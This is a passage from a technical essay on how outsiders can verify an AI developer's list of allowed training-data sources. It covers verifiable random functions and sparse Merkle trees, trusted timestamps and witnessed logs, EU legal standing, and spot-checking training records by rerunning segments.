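where H₂ is another hash function. It sends y, s and t to the publisher, who computes gᵗ × Kˢ and hᵗ × yˢ, puts them in the last two places of H₂ and checks that the result is s. Because t + k × s = r, the two products equal gʳ and hʳ if the developer was honest.

This example uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after 11 steps. Let k = 7, so K = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13, and suppose h = 3. Then y = 3⁷ mod 23 = 2. If r = 5, the developer hashes gʳ = 9 and hʳ = 13. If the hash gives s = 4, then t = 5 − 28 = −23, which is 10 modulo 11. The publisher computes 2¹⁰ × 13⁴ mod 23 = 9 and 3¹⁰ × 2⁴ mod 23 = 13, which match the values the developer hashed.

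The formula in the paper by Meiklejohn and colleagues leaves y out of the hash, which would let a developer cheat. The developer could replace hʳ with any group element b, compute s and t, and only then choose a y that makes hᵗ × yˢ equal b. In the example, if b = 16 and the hash again gives 4, the false value y = 8 passes the check. A false y would send a listed publisher to the wrong position, which would almost certainly be empty, and the developer could present this as false proof that the publisher was absent. Including y in the hash prevents this because the developer has to fix y before learning s. RFC 9381, the IETF's later VRF standard, includes y.

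### Committing to the list and answering a question

To commit to version 1, the developer does the following:

1. It creates a VRF key pair.
2. For each provider, it computes the VRF value and hashes it to get a position.
3. It picks a random salt for each provider and computes the salted leaf.
4. It puts the leaves at their positions and builds a Merkle tree that skips empty branches.
5. It registers the root and the VRF public key in the log.

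If the developer didn't register the public key, it could later switch to another one and move the publisher's position.

Suppose positions have four bits and the list has three providers, at 0010, 0111 and 1100. The first two both begin with 0, so they sit below a node labelled 0. The publisher's position is 0101. To prove that it is empty, the developer shows node 0, the labels and hashes of its two children, and the path from node 0 to the root. Any leaf at 0101 would be below node 0, but 0101 doesn't begin with either child's label, so the publisher is absent. The developer can't misreport the labels, because each node's hash covers them. The publisher learns that 0010 and 0111 are occupied, but it can't compute the position of any other name or test a guess against a salted leaf.

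The publisher checks the answer in three steps:

1. It checks the VRF proof for its own identifier and hashes y to get its position.
2. If the answer is "absent", it checks the proof that the position is empty. If the answer is "present", it checks the inclusion proof for the leaf there and uses the salt to confirm that the leaf contains its identifier.
3. It compares the root from step 2 with the one in the log, and accepts the answer only if every check succeeds.

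Meiklejohn and colleagues' pseudocode swaps the two cases in step 2, presumably by mistake, since a program that followed it would reject every honest answer. The salt check comes from Chase and colleagues. Even a correct proof of absence shows only that an item is not on the committed list.

Unlike RSA and pairing-based accumulators, the design needs no trusted setup. However, a powerful quantum computer could recover k from K. Someone who had kept old proofs could then resume guessing names by computing each candidate's position.

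### Individual items or whole datasets

An entry can stand for a whole dataset or for a single item, such as an article. If each entry stands for an article, the publisher could check for a text from its archive and might discover that the archive had arrived through the firm that resells crawled pages. Hashes match only when the texts are identical, so a stray header in the publisher's copy would produce a misleading "absent" result.

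Smaller collections are easier to cover in full. A developer that adapts someone else's image model to a visual style might add only a few hundred images. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that the developer could prove it had added no new copyrighted images and leave others to scrutinize the original model.

They tested the method with Parakeet's code on sets of up to 100 million entries. Committing to the largest set took 96 seconds, and proving or checking one answer took tens of microseconds. Larger sets did not fit in memory, but they expect that a version using disk storage could handle billions of entries.

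The 96-second figure may understate the time needed for a real training set. It comes to less than a microsecond per entry, and Meiklejohn and colleagues give no separate figure for the VRF. In the older Java prototype by Chase and colleagues, one VRF computation took about 1.3 milliseconds, so 100 million would take about 36 hours on a single processor. Newer code is faster, and the developer can divide the work among many processors. For 300 providers, even the Java prototype would take about 0.4 seconds.

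The original kind of zero-knowledge set also hides the number of entries, but its proofs are larger. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) used one to check training records against a bank's private dataset. Each check added 20 KB and 4.5 milliseconds, regardless of the dataset's size. Checking 40 million files would therefore require 800 GB of proofs and 50 hours of computation.

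### What still leaks

The faster design reveals roughly how many entries the list has, because proofs get longer as the tree grows. The log also shows when each version appeared. If the developer registered version 2 a week after a provider lost a copyright case, readers could guess that it had dropped that provider. The developer could add meaningless random entries to disguise the list's size, but then an auditor would have to confirm that they were meaningless. The accumulators that Baldimtsi and colleagues propose hide the size of the set and even whether an update added or removed something. However, they can prove only that an entry is present, and it is an open problem whether such a design can also prove that one is absent.

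Reusing the key and salts for every version would reveal more. Chase and colleagues found that in earlier messaging directories, someone who had once looked up Bob's key could track when it changed just by watching the proofs for their own key. Similarly, a provider could compare its proofs for versions 1 and 2 and see that a neighbouring leaf had disappeared. The developer can prevent this by choosing a new VRF key and new salts for each version. But outsiders can then no longer check that version 2 dropped only one provider and added only two, so an auditor would need to see both lists.

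A rival could also submit 5,000 names and reconstruct the list from the answers. Chase and colleagues assume that a messaging service controls who may look up whom, for example by answering Bob's queries about Alice only if he is among her contacts. The developer could likewise answer questions about an organisation only when they come from that organisation, after checking that it controls the relevant domain.

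That would keep the list from rivals, but the developer would still learn that the publisher was investigating it. A trade association could ask on behalf of all its 4,000 members at once, so the developer couldn't tell which member suspected it.

### What outsiders can no longer monitor

A monitor can still catch the developer registering two different version 1s of a secret list. But unlike a monitor of website certificates, it can't read the entries, so it would miss a vague entry such as "licensed news content" or a second entry for Harbour Press under another name.

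Suppose version 1 included a notorious collection of pirated books. A journalist reading a published list would probably notice it. If the list were secret, an author who asked about their own name would receive a valid proof of absence, because the entry names the collection and not the authors. The rule that organisations may ask only about themselves would prevent anyone with a reason to object from asking about the collection.

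Auditing a secret list also depends on people remembering to check it. Chase and colleagues imagine a messaging app that checks its user's key in the background and alerts the user only if something is wrong. Publishers have no comparable software, and a small publisher may never learn that it could ask whether its work is on the list.

### Showing the list to a regulator

The developer could instead give the full list to a regulator in confidence. This needs only an ordinary commitment to the whole list, which the regulator can check against its copy. The regulator could spot the pirated books, the vague entries and any padding. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest a similar role for a regulator in checking training data, provided it is trusted to see the data and doesn't collude with the developer. But the publisher would have to trust the regulator's result, and the regulator might not have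 the staff or the authority to answer every publisher.

Confidential disclosure can also create legal problems. Sharma gives the example of a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training a model on stolen customer records. Handing the records to an auditor might breach the EU's data protection rules, which limit the use of personal data to the purposes for which it was collected. This is a minor concern for a list of 300 companies but could be a serious one if the entries were individual training records.

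For the developer's list, the two methods work better together. The developer would build the zero-knowledge set and give the regulator the list, the salts and the VRF key. The regulator could then recompute the root in the log to confirm that publishers' answers come from the list it inspected. The regulator could also answer publishers itself, so the developer wouldn't learn who had asked. Publishers would have to trust the regulator to keep their questions private, but they could check the answers against the log.

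## Proving when the list was fixed: trusted timestamps compared with logs

A valid proof that the publisher is absent from version 1 proves little if the developer wrote version 1 in October, after the publisher complained. The developer says it finalized the list on 2 March 2026, two weeks before it started training. The dates on its own files are weak evidence, because anyone who administers a computer can change them. The date has to come from somebody else, either a timestamp authority or the people who run and check a log.

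### An RFC 3161 request and response

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, defined the standard protocol for timestamp authorities, known as RFC 3161. The developer would use it as follows:

1. It hashes its signed statement about version 1, including the signature, so that one timestamp dates both.
2. It sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and a *nonce*, a large random number that it uses only once.
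3. The authority checks that it accepts the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It adds the time and signs the result, called a *token*, with a key that it uses only for timestamps.
4. The developer checks the signature, the authority's certificate, the hash and the nonce, and rejects the token if any of them is wrong.

These are the token's main fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
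|---|---|---|
| Hash | SHA-256 hash of the statement | Identifies what the authority stamped |
| Time | 20260302140000Z | Gives the time in UTC, here 14:00:00 on 2 March 2026 |
| Accuracy | 1 second | Limits how far the true time can be from the stated one |
| Serial number | 5001 | Distinguishes this token from all others by the same authority |
| Policy | A code for the authority's rules | Identifies the conditions under which the authority issued the token |
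| Nonce | The number from the request | Shows that the reply is not a copy of an old one |

This token proves that the hash existed by 14:00:01 on 2 March, provided that the authority was honest, its clock was right and its key was safe. The list could be much older. Starling Lab's *Time for Trusted Timestamping* (2024) notes that it is easier to prove something was made after a certain date, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. Including the hash of version 1 in version 2 similarly proves that version 2 was completed after version 1, because nobody could have known the hash before version 1 existed.

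The token doesn't date the training run. The start date of 16 March comes from the developer's own records, unless the developer timestamps those too. Even then, a reader can put two tokens in order only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, or if the same authority issued both and set a field that guarantees their order. If the developer stamped its list at 14:00:00 and its training settings 1.5 seconds later, each with an accuracy of one second, the times alone wouldn't show which came first. With two weeks between list and training, the developer doesn't need the guarantee, but it might if it approved a tool server seconds before calling it.

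### Backdating, stolen keys and expiry

An authority that colludes with the developer can put any time in a token, and so can anyone who steals the authority's key. After a theft, readers can no longer trust any token signed with that key, because a token forged in October with a March date looks just like one issued in March. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that the developer get a second token from another authority, whose key a forger would also need.

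An honest developer can also lose its evidence if the timestamping authority forgets to say why it revoked a certificate. When an authority retires a key, it revokes the matching certificate. If it gives a harmless reason, such as closing the service, older tokens stay valid. If it gives no reason, readers must treat every token signed with the key as invalid.

The authority's keys also expire. A copyright case over the spring training run might reach court in 2036, when the authority's 2026 key has expired and its signature method may be weak. The developer therefore has to renew the evidence while the old token is still trustworthy, by getting a new token that covers both the list and the old token. A court can check the new token first, then check whether the old one was valid on the renewal date. The second check requires revocation records from that date, so Adams and colleagues recommend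 renewal by timestamp only if authentic copies of those records exist, and by a notary otherwise. If the hash function is weakening, the developer should also hash the list again with a newer one.

### The many-lists trick

None of these precautions stops a developer from timestamping several lists and later showing whichever one suits it. Under RFC 3161, the authority must not examine a hash beyond checking its length, and must not name the requester in the token. These rules protect confidential documents, but they also mean that an honest authority can stamp ten versions of the same list without knowing it, and that the tokens don't show that one developer requested them all.

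Counting tokens wouldn't solve the problem, because a single token can cover many lists. Suppose that in March the developer doesn't know which of 20 doubtful sources it will end up using. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. The developer writes a list for each one, puts the hashes of all the lists in one Merkle tree and timestamps the root. The lists come to roughly 6 GB, which an ordinary computer can hash in under a minute. In October, the developer picks the list that matches what it used and presents it with the 20 hashes (640 bytes) that connect it to the root. The March date is genuine, even though the developer hadn't decided which sources to use by then.

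A log can expose rival lists, but only under these conditions:

- **One identity.** Readers accept only lists registered under an issuer and subject that the developer announced in advance. Otherwise it could register rivals through a subsidiary.
- **One list per entry.** Each entry commits to a single list in a published format. If a bare hash were acceptable, it could be the root of a million lists.
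- **Somebody looks.** A monitor reads the log and reports any second version 1.

With these rules, the developer gains nothing from a rival list under another name, and any rival list under the developer's own name is visible. Timestamps can't offer the same protection. Even if each token could cover only one list, so that the developer had to request a million tokens for a million lists, the publisher couldn't count them.

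### Linked timestamps and accumulators

Haber and Stornetta tackled backdating in 1990, and Adams and colleagues list two patents that they filed that August. Their solution was to link each timestamp to the one before it. In simplified form, the authority computes

linkₙ = H(linkₙ₋₁ ‖ hashₙ ‖ timeₙ)

for each request and gives the result to the customer. If the developer's statement is request 5,001, the authority can't replace it in October, because every later link would change and other customers already hold those links. It could still build a second chain and show it to one reader. To prevent this, the authority can publish its latest link at regular intervals, for example in a newspaper.

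A transparency log gives the same protection with shorter proofs. A checker would have to recompute nearly 995,000 links to connect request 5,001 to link 1,000,000, while an inclusion proof in a log of that size needs 20 hashes. But neither linking nor a log's tree stops the many-lists trick, because the developer did submit its root in March.

Benaloh and de Mare proposed timestamping in rounds instead. Everyone who submits a document during a round, such as a day, adds its hash to one accumulator. The participants record the final value, and each keeps a membership proof. With a 2048-bit RSA accumulator, the public record for 2 March would be one 256-byte number, however many people took part. The method can't establish the order of documents within a round, because the final value is the same whatever order the hashes are added in. It also depends on an honest setup, because anyone who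 knew the secret factors could backdate a list from October to March.

### An archive that can prove a file did not exist

Companies in regulated industries have to keep millions of emails and other records, too many to send to a timestamp authority one by one. In *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage*, Oprea and Bowers designed a system for such companies and tested it on emails from the energy company Enron. A company's own server hashes each document before archiving it and adds the hash to a tree. At the end of each round, the server sends a short commitment, for example 32 bytes, to an outside party for safekeeping. An auditor can use these commitments to check a proof that a document existed in a given round, or that the company had not yet archived it.

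As in a sparse Merkle tree, the document's hash determines its position, so the server can prove that a position was empty. Each node also keeps its earlier hashes, labelled with the rounds in which they changed, so the server can produce a proof for any past round without storing a complete copy of the tree for each round.

Proofs of non-existence address *forward-dating*, making a document look newer than it is. Oprea and Bowers note that ordinary timestamps can't prevent this, because anyone can have a document stamped again. Suppose the developer wrote version 2 in March but wanted to claim that it approved the two new providers only in September. It could timestamp version 2 in both months and show only the later token. If version 2 had gone into the archive in March, the server could not prove that it was missing before September.

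The system has to withstand an employee who has full control of the server but can't alter commitments that have already left the company. Oprea and Bowers assume that this employee can't predict which documents will matter later, such as emails a court will demand. That assumption fails for an allowed list, because the developer knows from the start that outsiders will ask for it. The developer could archive a million versions on 2 March and later prove that any one of them existed that day. A publisher given one proof couldn't find the other versions, though an auditor with access to the whole archive could.

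A proof of non-existence also covers only one exact file. If the developer added a space to version 2 or changed the salt in a commitment, the server could prove that the altered file was absent in March. The design assumes that every document reaches the server before it is archived, so it can't reveal a list that the developer kept on a laptop.

### Anchoring in a blockchain

A developer that doesn't want to rely on any single authority can put a hash in a Bitcoin transaction. Once several blocks follow the one with the transaction, removing the hash would take enormous computing power. OpenTimestamps, a free tool, combines hashes from many users so that they can share one transaction.

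The date is less exact than one from a good timestamp authority. Ge, Sun and Szalachowski (2019), in *Permissionless Blockchains and Secure Logging*, give a range of two hours for Bitcoin's block times and warn that the times can be manipulated. They suggest that authorities could stamp messages that refer to recent blocks and add these messages to the chain, so that a reader could date the blocks in between more precisely. But an error of even a day would not matter to a developer with a two-week gap.

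Most blockchain methods are as vulnerable to the many-lists trick as an ordinary timestamp, since the hash in the transaction could be the root of a million lists. One exception is Catena, which is covered in the survey by Ge and colleagues. It relies on Bitcoin's ban on spending the same coin twice, because each new statement has to spend a coin from the transaction that carried the previous statement. Two rival successors to version 1 would have to spend the same coin, and the network would accept only one. However, the developer could start two Catena logs, so it has to announce the first transaction of the real one in advance.

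Everyone can see anything in a public blockchain, and it is practically permanent, so the developer should publish only a salted commitment. Starling Lab recommends RFC 3161 with a reputable authority unless a project must avoid trusting anyone, and adds that people can use both methods. This advice seems right for an audit of allowed sources, because the publisher is mainly worried about the developer, and an established timestamp authority has little reason to lie for the developer.

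### Why a log's own time and order are weak evidence

Many logs attach a time to each entry, but this time may come from the operator's own clock. Sigstore's *Timestamps* acknowledges that outsiders can't verify the clock used by version 1 of Rekor, its public log, and that the log's tree doesn't cover the time. The operator could therefore change an entry's time from October to March without changing the root, and every inclusion and consistency proof would still pass. Certificate Transparency prevents this change by including the time in the hashed entry, but the operator could still have entered the wrong time to begin with.

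The order of entries in a log is more reliable than their recorded times, because the operator can't insert an entry before others that readers have already seen. But the order shows only which entry the operator added first. If version 1 of a list is entry 5 and a rival version is entry 900, a reader can't tell from their positions alone whether days or months passed between them, or which version the developer wrote first. A reader also can't compare positions in two different logs to tell which entry was added first.

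To date an entry from its position in the log, a reader needs dated points before and after it. Sigstore's 2021 post *It's ten o'clock, do you know where your private keys are?* describes a plan to add such points to Rekor every hour, using the average time from several outside servers. In the post's example, entry 4,721 lies between points at 15:28 and 16:30, so the operator must have added it between those times.

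### What witness timestamps add

Witnesses can supply dated points as part of their normal work. In Sigsum, a project that designs witnessed logs, each log state includes a time, and witnesses must refuse to sign a state more than five minutes old. The rule was meant to stop an operator from showing monitors an old state and hiding recent entries from them. Sigsum's *Timestamp reflections* explains that it also creates a timestamping service with no single authority:

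1. The developer saves a log state with witness signatures. Suppose the time in it is 10:00 and the log has 8,200 entries, numbered 0 to 8,199.
2. It submits its statement, which becomes entry 8,203.
3. It gets an inclusion proof for a later state, also with witness signatures, from 10:04.
4. Anyone can now confirm that the entry was not in the first state but is in the second, so the operator added it between the two.

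Because witnesses accept states up to five minutes old, the true time could be as late as 10:09. The log must also reject exact duplicates, or the operator could add an old statement again and make it look new.

Faking a date takes more dishonest witnesses than supporting a split view. With a threshold of five out of seven witnesses, a split view needs three dishonest ones. To backdate a state from October to March, the operator would need five, since no honest witness would sign a state seven months old. Sigsum treats timestamping as a side effect and not a strict requirement, so anyone who relies on it should check the rules a log's witnesses follow.

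### How Sigstore combines a log with timestamp authorities

Sigstore's signing certificates last only ten minutes, and a verifier accepts a signature only if a trusted time falls within that period. A developer is supposed to discard its signing key after use, but it could keep the March key and sign a different version 1 in October. If the trusted time came from Rekor's clock alone, an operator who colluded with the developer could backdate the October signature so that the verifier accepted it.

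In 2021, Sigstore built an RFC 3161 timestamping service into Rekor and logged the tokens automatically. According to openSUSE's *File CHANGELOG.md of Package rekor*, version 0.7.0 removed that service. Sigstore later added support for separate timestamp authorities and recommends that they timestamp the signature instead of the file, because the verifier needs to know when the signature was made.

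The new version of the log, Rekor v2, relies entirely on separate timestamp authorities. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025) explains that the log no longer returns signed times, so the user's software gets a token from a dedicated service. Sigstore runs a public one, and users can choose another. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes a tool that signs to the new log only if the user has set up a timestamp authority.

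Rekor v2 runs in production, but only for those who choose it. Sigstore planned to switch everyone over but has since announced that its public service will stay on Rekor v1 "for the foreseeable future". Switching would break some existing software, and the move to signatures that resist quantum computers will do so again, so Sigstore wants to limit the disruption. Sigstore's signing program, Cosign, requests a timestamp token from an authority "when appropriate", so the developer should check that the signed bundle contains one.

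Sigstore's default log and default timestamp authority have the same operator, sigstore.dev. Using both gives little extra protection when one organisation runs them, so a developer that uses Sigstore to date an allowed list should add a token from an unrelated authority.

Rival lists are also harder to find in Rekor v2, which has no search index and starts a new log at least once a year. A monitor has to read the entries of every log in which the developer might have registered a list. Sigstore plans a separate service to replace the search index.

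The most serious weakness is that the token dates the signature and not the log entry. The developer could sign and timestamp ten versions of the list on 2 March, wait until October and upload only the version that suits it. The signature would have a genuine March date, and the log would not contain the other nine versions. A monitor that had been reading the log would notice that the entry was late, but the publisher couldn't detect this from the token and the inclusion proof. To prevent this, the developer should register the list first and then have an authority timestamp the log's receipt. Since the receipt can't exist until the entry is in the log, its timestamp shows that the developer had registered the list by then.

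### Legal standing in the European Union

The European Union's eIDAS Regulation, which covers electronic signatures and similar services, bars courts from rejecting a timestamp or ledger as evidence solely because it is electronic. Nor may they reject one solely because it is not *qualified*, meaning that it does not come from a supervised provider that meets extra requirements. Qualified services have these further advantages:

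| | Qualified timestamp | Qualified electronic ledger |
|---|---|---|
| What a court presumes | The date and time are accurate and the data is unchanged | The records are in a unique and accurate chronological order and are unchanged |
| Who made the record | Not stated in an RFC 3161 token | The ledger must establish the origin of each record |
| How it would help the developer | To show that version 1 existed on 2 March | To show that version 1 came before version 2 |

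With a qualified timestamp, the publisher would have to find evidence against the date of 2 March, and the developer would not have to prove that the authority's clock was right. Neither presumption covers whether version 1 was the only list.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets technical standards for qualified timestamps. Authorities that follow it support RFC 3161 over an encrypted web connection, keep their keys in certified hardware and put a standard marker in each qualified token. The marker is only the authority's own declaration, so an auditor should also look up the authority in the official lists of qualified services.

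The rules for ledgers are newer. The European Commission adopted them in December 2025 (*Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2025/2531 de la Comisión*, 2025, Spanish text). They don't require a blockchain. A provider can secure the order of records with lists or trees of hashes, or use qualified timestamps instead. A transparency log could therefore qualify if a qualified provider ran it, but a receipt from an ordinary public log carries no legal presumption.

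Users of a qualified ledger have to sign their records with an advanced signature or seal based on a qualified certificate. This would help meet the condition that every list be registered under one known identity. But the eIDAS Regulation doesn't require qualified ledgers to be publicly accessible, so the publisher might not be able to look for rival lists.

### The methods compared

The table assumes that the log has witnesses who check the time, and that each method is used on its own.

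| | Timestamp authority | Linked timestamps | Witnessed log | Oprea and Bowers' archive | Blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust** | One authority and its key | The authority's clock; later links protect the order | Enough honest witnesses | The party that stores the commitments | Most of the network's computing power |
| **Ordering** | Only if times are far enough apart | Exact within one chain | Exact within one log | By round | By block |
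| **Discovery of rival lists** | No | No | Yes, with one identity, one list per entry and a monitor | Only by an auditor with the whole archive | Only with a design such as Catena |
| **Proof of absence** | No | No | Only by reading every entry | Yes, for an exact file in a given round | Only by reading every entry |
| **Privacy** | Authority sees a hash | Authority sees a hash, and others may see links | Everyone sees the issuer, and a hash if the list is secret | Outside party sees one commitment per round | Everyone sees a hash |
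| **Cost** | Free or a small fee | Similar, plus regular publication | Often free to submit, but someone must pay for monitoring | A server and an outside party | A transaction fee, which users can share |
| **Offline checking** | Yes, with certificates and revocation records | Yes, with a published link and the steps to it | Yes for the date, no for rival lists | Yes, with the stored commitment | Yes, with saved block data |
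| **Legal standing in the EU** | Presumed date if qualified | No presumption unless qualified | Presumed order if a qualified ledger | No presumption unless qualified | Presumed order if a qualified ledger |

### Which to choose

A timestamp alone is enough when the other party already has the list. Suppose the developer sends version 1 to a large customer on 2 March as part of a contract. The developer can't later switch to a different list, because the customer has a copy. They only need to be able to prove the date if there is a dispute, and a qualified timestamp lets them do that without revealing the contract to anyone else. The developer should get a second timestamp from another authority in case the first authority's key is stolen.

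A witnessed log alone works well when many people need to follow a list that changes often. If the developer adds and drops tool servers every week, its customers will want to see every version in order and be sure that none has disappeared. The witnesses' times are accurate to within minutes, and a formal presumption about the date would add little.

For the dispute with the publisher, the developer needs both. Before training starts on 16 March, it should do the following:

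1. Announce the issuer, the subject, the list format and the logs that it will use.
2. Register its signed statement about version 1 in those logs and collect the receipts.
3. Have two unrelated authorities, at least one of them qualified, stamp the statement and the receipts together.
4. Store the list, the salts, the receipts, the tokens and the revocation records, and renew the tokens before they expire.

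In October, the publisher can check that both tokens predate the training run and that the receipts match version 1. The publisher or a monitor working for it can then search the named logs for any other version 1 that the developer registered before 16 March.

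## Tying the list to the data used in training

Even if version 1 of the list omits the publisher, predates the training run and no conflicting version 1 exists, the developer could still have trained on the paywalled archive. The proofs, receipts and timestamps cover only the list, not which files the training program read.

This is why Allen and colleagues warn that a record of provenance doesn't prove provenance. They give two more reasons why such records don't make a model trustworthy. First, a model's behaviour depends on the training procedure and the computing environment as well as the training data. Second, most training involves enough randomness that repeating it gives different weights, so they consider it infeasible, even in principle, to verify weights against a training pipeline.

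The publisher wants to know what went into the model, so the argument about behaviour matters little to it. The argument about randomness matters more, because randomness rules out the obvious test of retraining the model on the listed data and comparing the results. Partial tests are more feasible than that argument implies. An auditor can rerun a short stretch of training and get almost the same weights, and some methods require no rerunning.

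Whatever the method, the auditor has to establish that every training example came from a source on the list, that the training record includes every example used, and that the recorded training produced the released model.

### A record of every batch

At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures how badly the model predicts them (the *loss*) and adjusts the weights slightly. A useful training record therefore identifies the examples in each batch and includes hashes of the weights before and after the step.

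The record also has to link the training examples to the files the suppliers delivered. Developers filter the files, remove duplicates and convert the text into *tokens*, which are short pieces of words. The processed data no longer matches the hashes in the allowed list, so the auditor must be able to rerun this processing on a sample of files.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* presents FG-Trac, a system that automatically logs when each example entered the pipeline, whether it went to training or testing, and when the program used it. Data contributors can look up their own entries and check them against a Merkle root on a blockchain. FG-Trac identifies each contributor by an unsalted hash of an ID, so someone might guess the ID.

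How much FG-Trac slows training varies widely. On a small image classifier, each pass through the data took 9.47 seconds instead of 9.31, an increase of less than 2%. On two models that diagnose autism and ADHD from brain scans, each pass took 2.5 and 2.9 times as long. FG-Trac spent part of that time estimating how much each example influenced the model, which an audit of sources doesn't need. The classifier's logs took up 1.2 GB for 60,000 images and 100 passes, or about 200 bytes per image per pass. At that rate, logging 40 million files once would take about 8 GB.

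FG-Trac assumes that the operator runs the logging as intended, and does not address an operator who switches it off or removes entries before committing to them. The training ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* goes further by committing to the weights as well as the documents in each batch. An auditor can check that the chain of entries is intact, starts from the expected weights and ends with the released model. But these checks don't establish that the developer carried out the training as recorded. A dishonest developer could enter Harbour Press articles in the ledger but train on the paywalled archive.

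### How many batches to check

An auditor can't examine millions of batches but can draw some at random. If a fraction f of the batches used unlisted data and the auditor checks k random ones, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a fraction f of the batches used unlisted data and the auditor checks k batches at random, the probability that every check misses is (1 − f)ᵏ. With f = 1% and k = 300, the auditor has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one such batch. If 10% of the batches used unlisted data, 29 checks would give about the same chance, but if only 0.1% did, the auditor would need 2,995.

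An auditor who checks random batches is much less likely to find a publisher's articles if the developer concentrates them in a few batches. Suppose a training run has 2.5 million batches of 4 million tokens each, and the publisher's archive has 40,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each. If the developer mixes the articles randomly into the whole run, about 1.6% of the batches contain one, and an auditor who checks 300 batches has a 99% chance of finding one. If the developer puts the whole archive in ten separate batches, the same 300 checks have only a 0.12% chance of finding an article. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check about a quarter of the run.

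The formula holds only under these conditions:

- **The record is complete.** If the developer leaves the batches with unlisted data out of the record, f is zero among the batches that the auditor can draw, and no number of checks will help.
- **The draws are unpredictable.** The developer must commit to the whole record before it learns which batches the auditor will check.
- **Each check is reliable.** If a check recognises a bad batch only half the time, the auditor has to use f ÷ 2 in the formula. The chance in the first example falls from 95% to 78%.

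To show that the record is complete, the developer must present a chain of training steps that begins with fresh random weights and ends with the released model. The weights at the end of each step must match those at the start of the next. The developer can then hide an extra batch only inside a recorded step, where rerunning that step could expose it.

Checking the examples in a batch against the list would catch a careless developer, whose record would show an unlisted source. A dishonest developer could falsify the record, so the auditor must also check whether the recorded examples produced the recorded change in the weights.

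### Rerunning parts of the training

Proof of learning, a 2021 scheme for showing who trained a model, introduced this kind of check. The trainer saves copies of the weights at intervals, called *checkpoints*, and a verifier reruns the training between some of them. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because the results of the same calculation can vary slightly between runs. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact replay is difficult to deploy on systems optimised for speed.

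Later researchers found ways to forge the records. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) classifies these attacks partly by the order in which the forger works. Some forgers choose false data or a false algorithm and train with it. Others work backwards, inventing a series of checkpoints that leads to the finished model and then producing data and settings that seem to explain those checkpoints. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that if two records with different examples lead to the same model, the model appears both to have used and not to have used the same examples. A developer could use this to remove the archive from its records.

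Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tried to prevent such forgeries by making the training depend on the exact dataset. The trainer computes a random seed,

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r),

where d₁ to dₙ are the examples and r is a number that the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the developer later replaces one article in the record, the seed changes, and the real checkpoints no longer fit the new starting weights and order.

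To check the order cheaply, Choi and colleagues use the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just seen. For an example d, the memorisation score is

average loss on examples held out of training − loss on d.

The score is the average loss on held-out examples minus the loss on d, so losses of 3.2 and 2.9 give a score of 0.3. It usually jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. Testing 1% of the examples in every segment between checkpoints adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. Choi and colleagues tried these tests on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints from models with up to a billion. The tests exposed simulated records that joined two training runs together or contained invented checkpoints.

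Rerunning a segment of training can reveal undisclosed data, which the memorisation test can't find because the verifier doesn't know which examples to try. Choi and colleagues added undisclosed computer code amounting to 5% of one segment's data, and the rerun ended at noticeably different weights. The weights had also moved unusually far during that segment, which would tell a verifier where to look. But the trainer could hide this by leaving out some of the declared data, and the method would miss a modest addition to a few segments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect copyright violations.

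The verifier also has to see the data, code and weights. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily in the later stages of training language models. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so the trainer doesn't know the data in advance and can't derive the seed from it.

### Spot-checks in 2026

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, measured how often random reruns expose invented training records. Their trainer publishes the settings in advance, saves the weights at the start and end of every 50-step segment, and commits to them with a Merkle root after each pass through the data. The verifier reruns randomly chosen segments and computes an error for each:

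error = (distance from rerun result to committed end) ÷ (distance from rerun result to committed start).

The error is close to zero if the trainer ran the segment honestly, and 1 if the trainer skipped it and committed the same weights as its start and end.

The results roughly matched the sampling formula. When trainers faked 10% of a run and the verifier checked ten segments, the formula predicted that at most 35% of the fakes would pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the kind of model. One fake passed because it began in the middle of a segment. The trainer had completed 35 of the segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58, within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. A developer that slipped a little unlisted data into a segment could also stay within the tolerance.

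The spot-checks rejected every run in which the trainer had corrupted at least 10% of the training examples, such as by changing their labels. Nguyen and colleagues expect reruns to expose data from outside the declared dataset too, but they did not test this directly. Their prototype also doesn't check that the segments join into a single run ending with the submitted model. A developer could therefore commit to segments from an honest run and submit a different model trained on the archive.

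Rerunning ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the models had at most 500,000 parameters. The whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained a reference model to set the tolerance and to look for unusual patterns in the trainer's reported statistics. The statistical test was little better than chance at spotting faked runs, so an auditor could drop it, but doing without the reference model would also require another way to set the tolerance.

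For a large model, saving checkpoints and rerunning parts of the training would take a lot of storage and computation. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, including the data needed to resume training, can take up more than 10 terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to save space by dividing the calculation into blocks of layers and steps and recording only what passes between blocks. If the developer with 2.5 million batches saved a checkpoint every 1,000 batches, rerunning 300 of the 2,500 segments would still take 12% of the original run's computation. If the archive was in only one segment, the auditor would have a 12% chance of choosing it.

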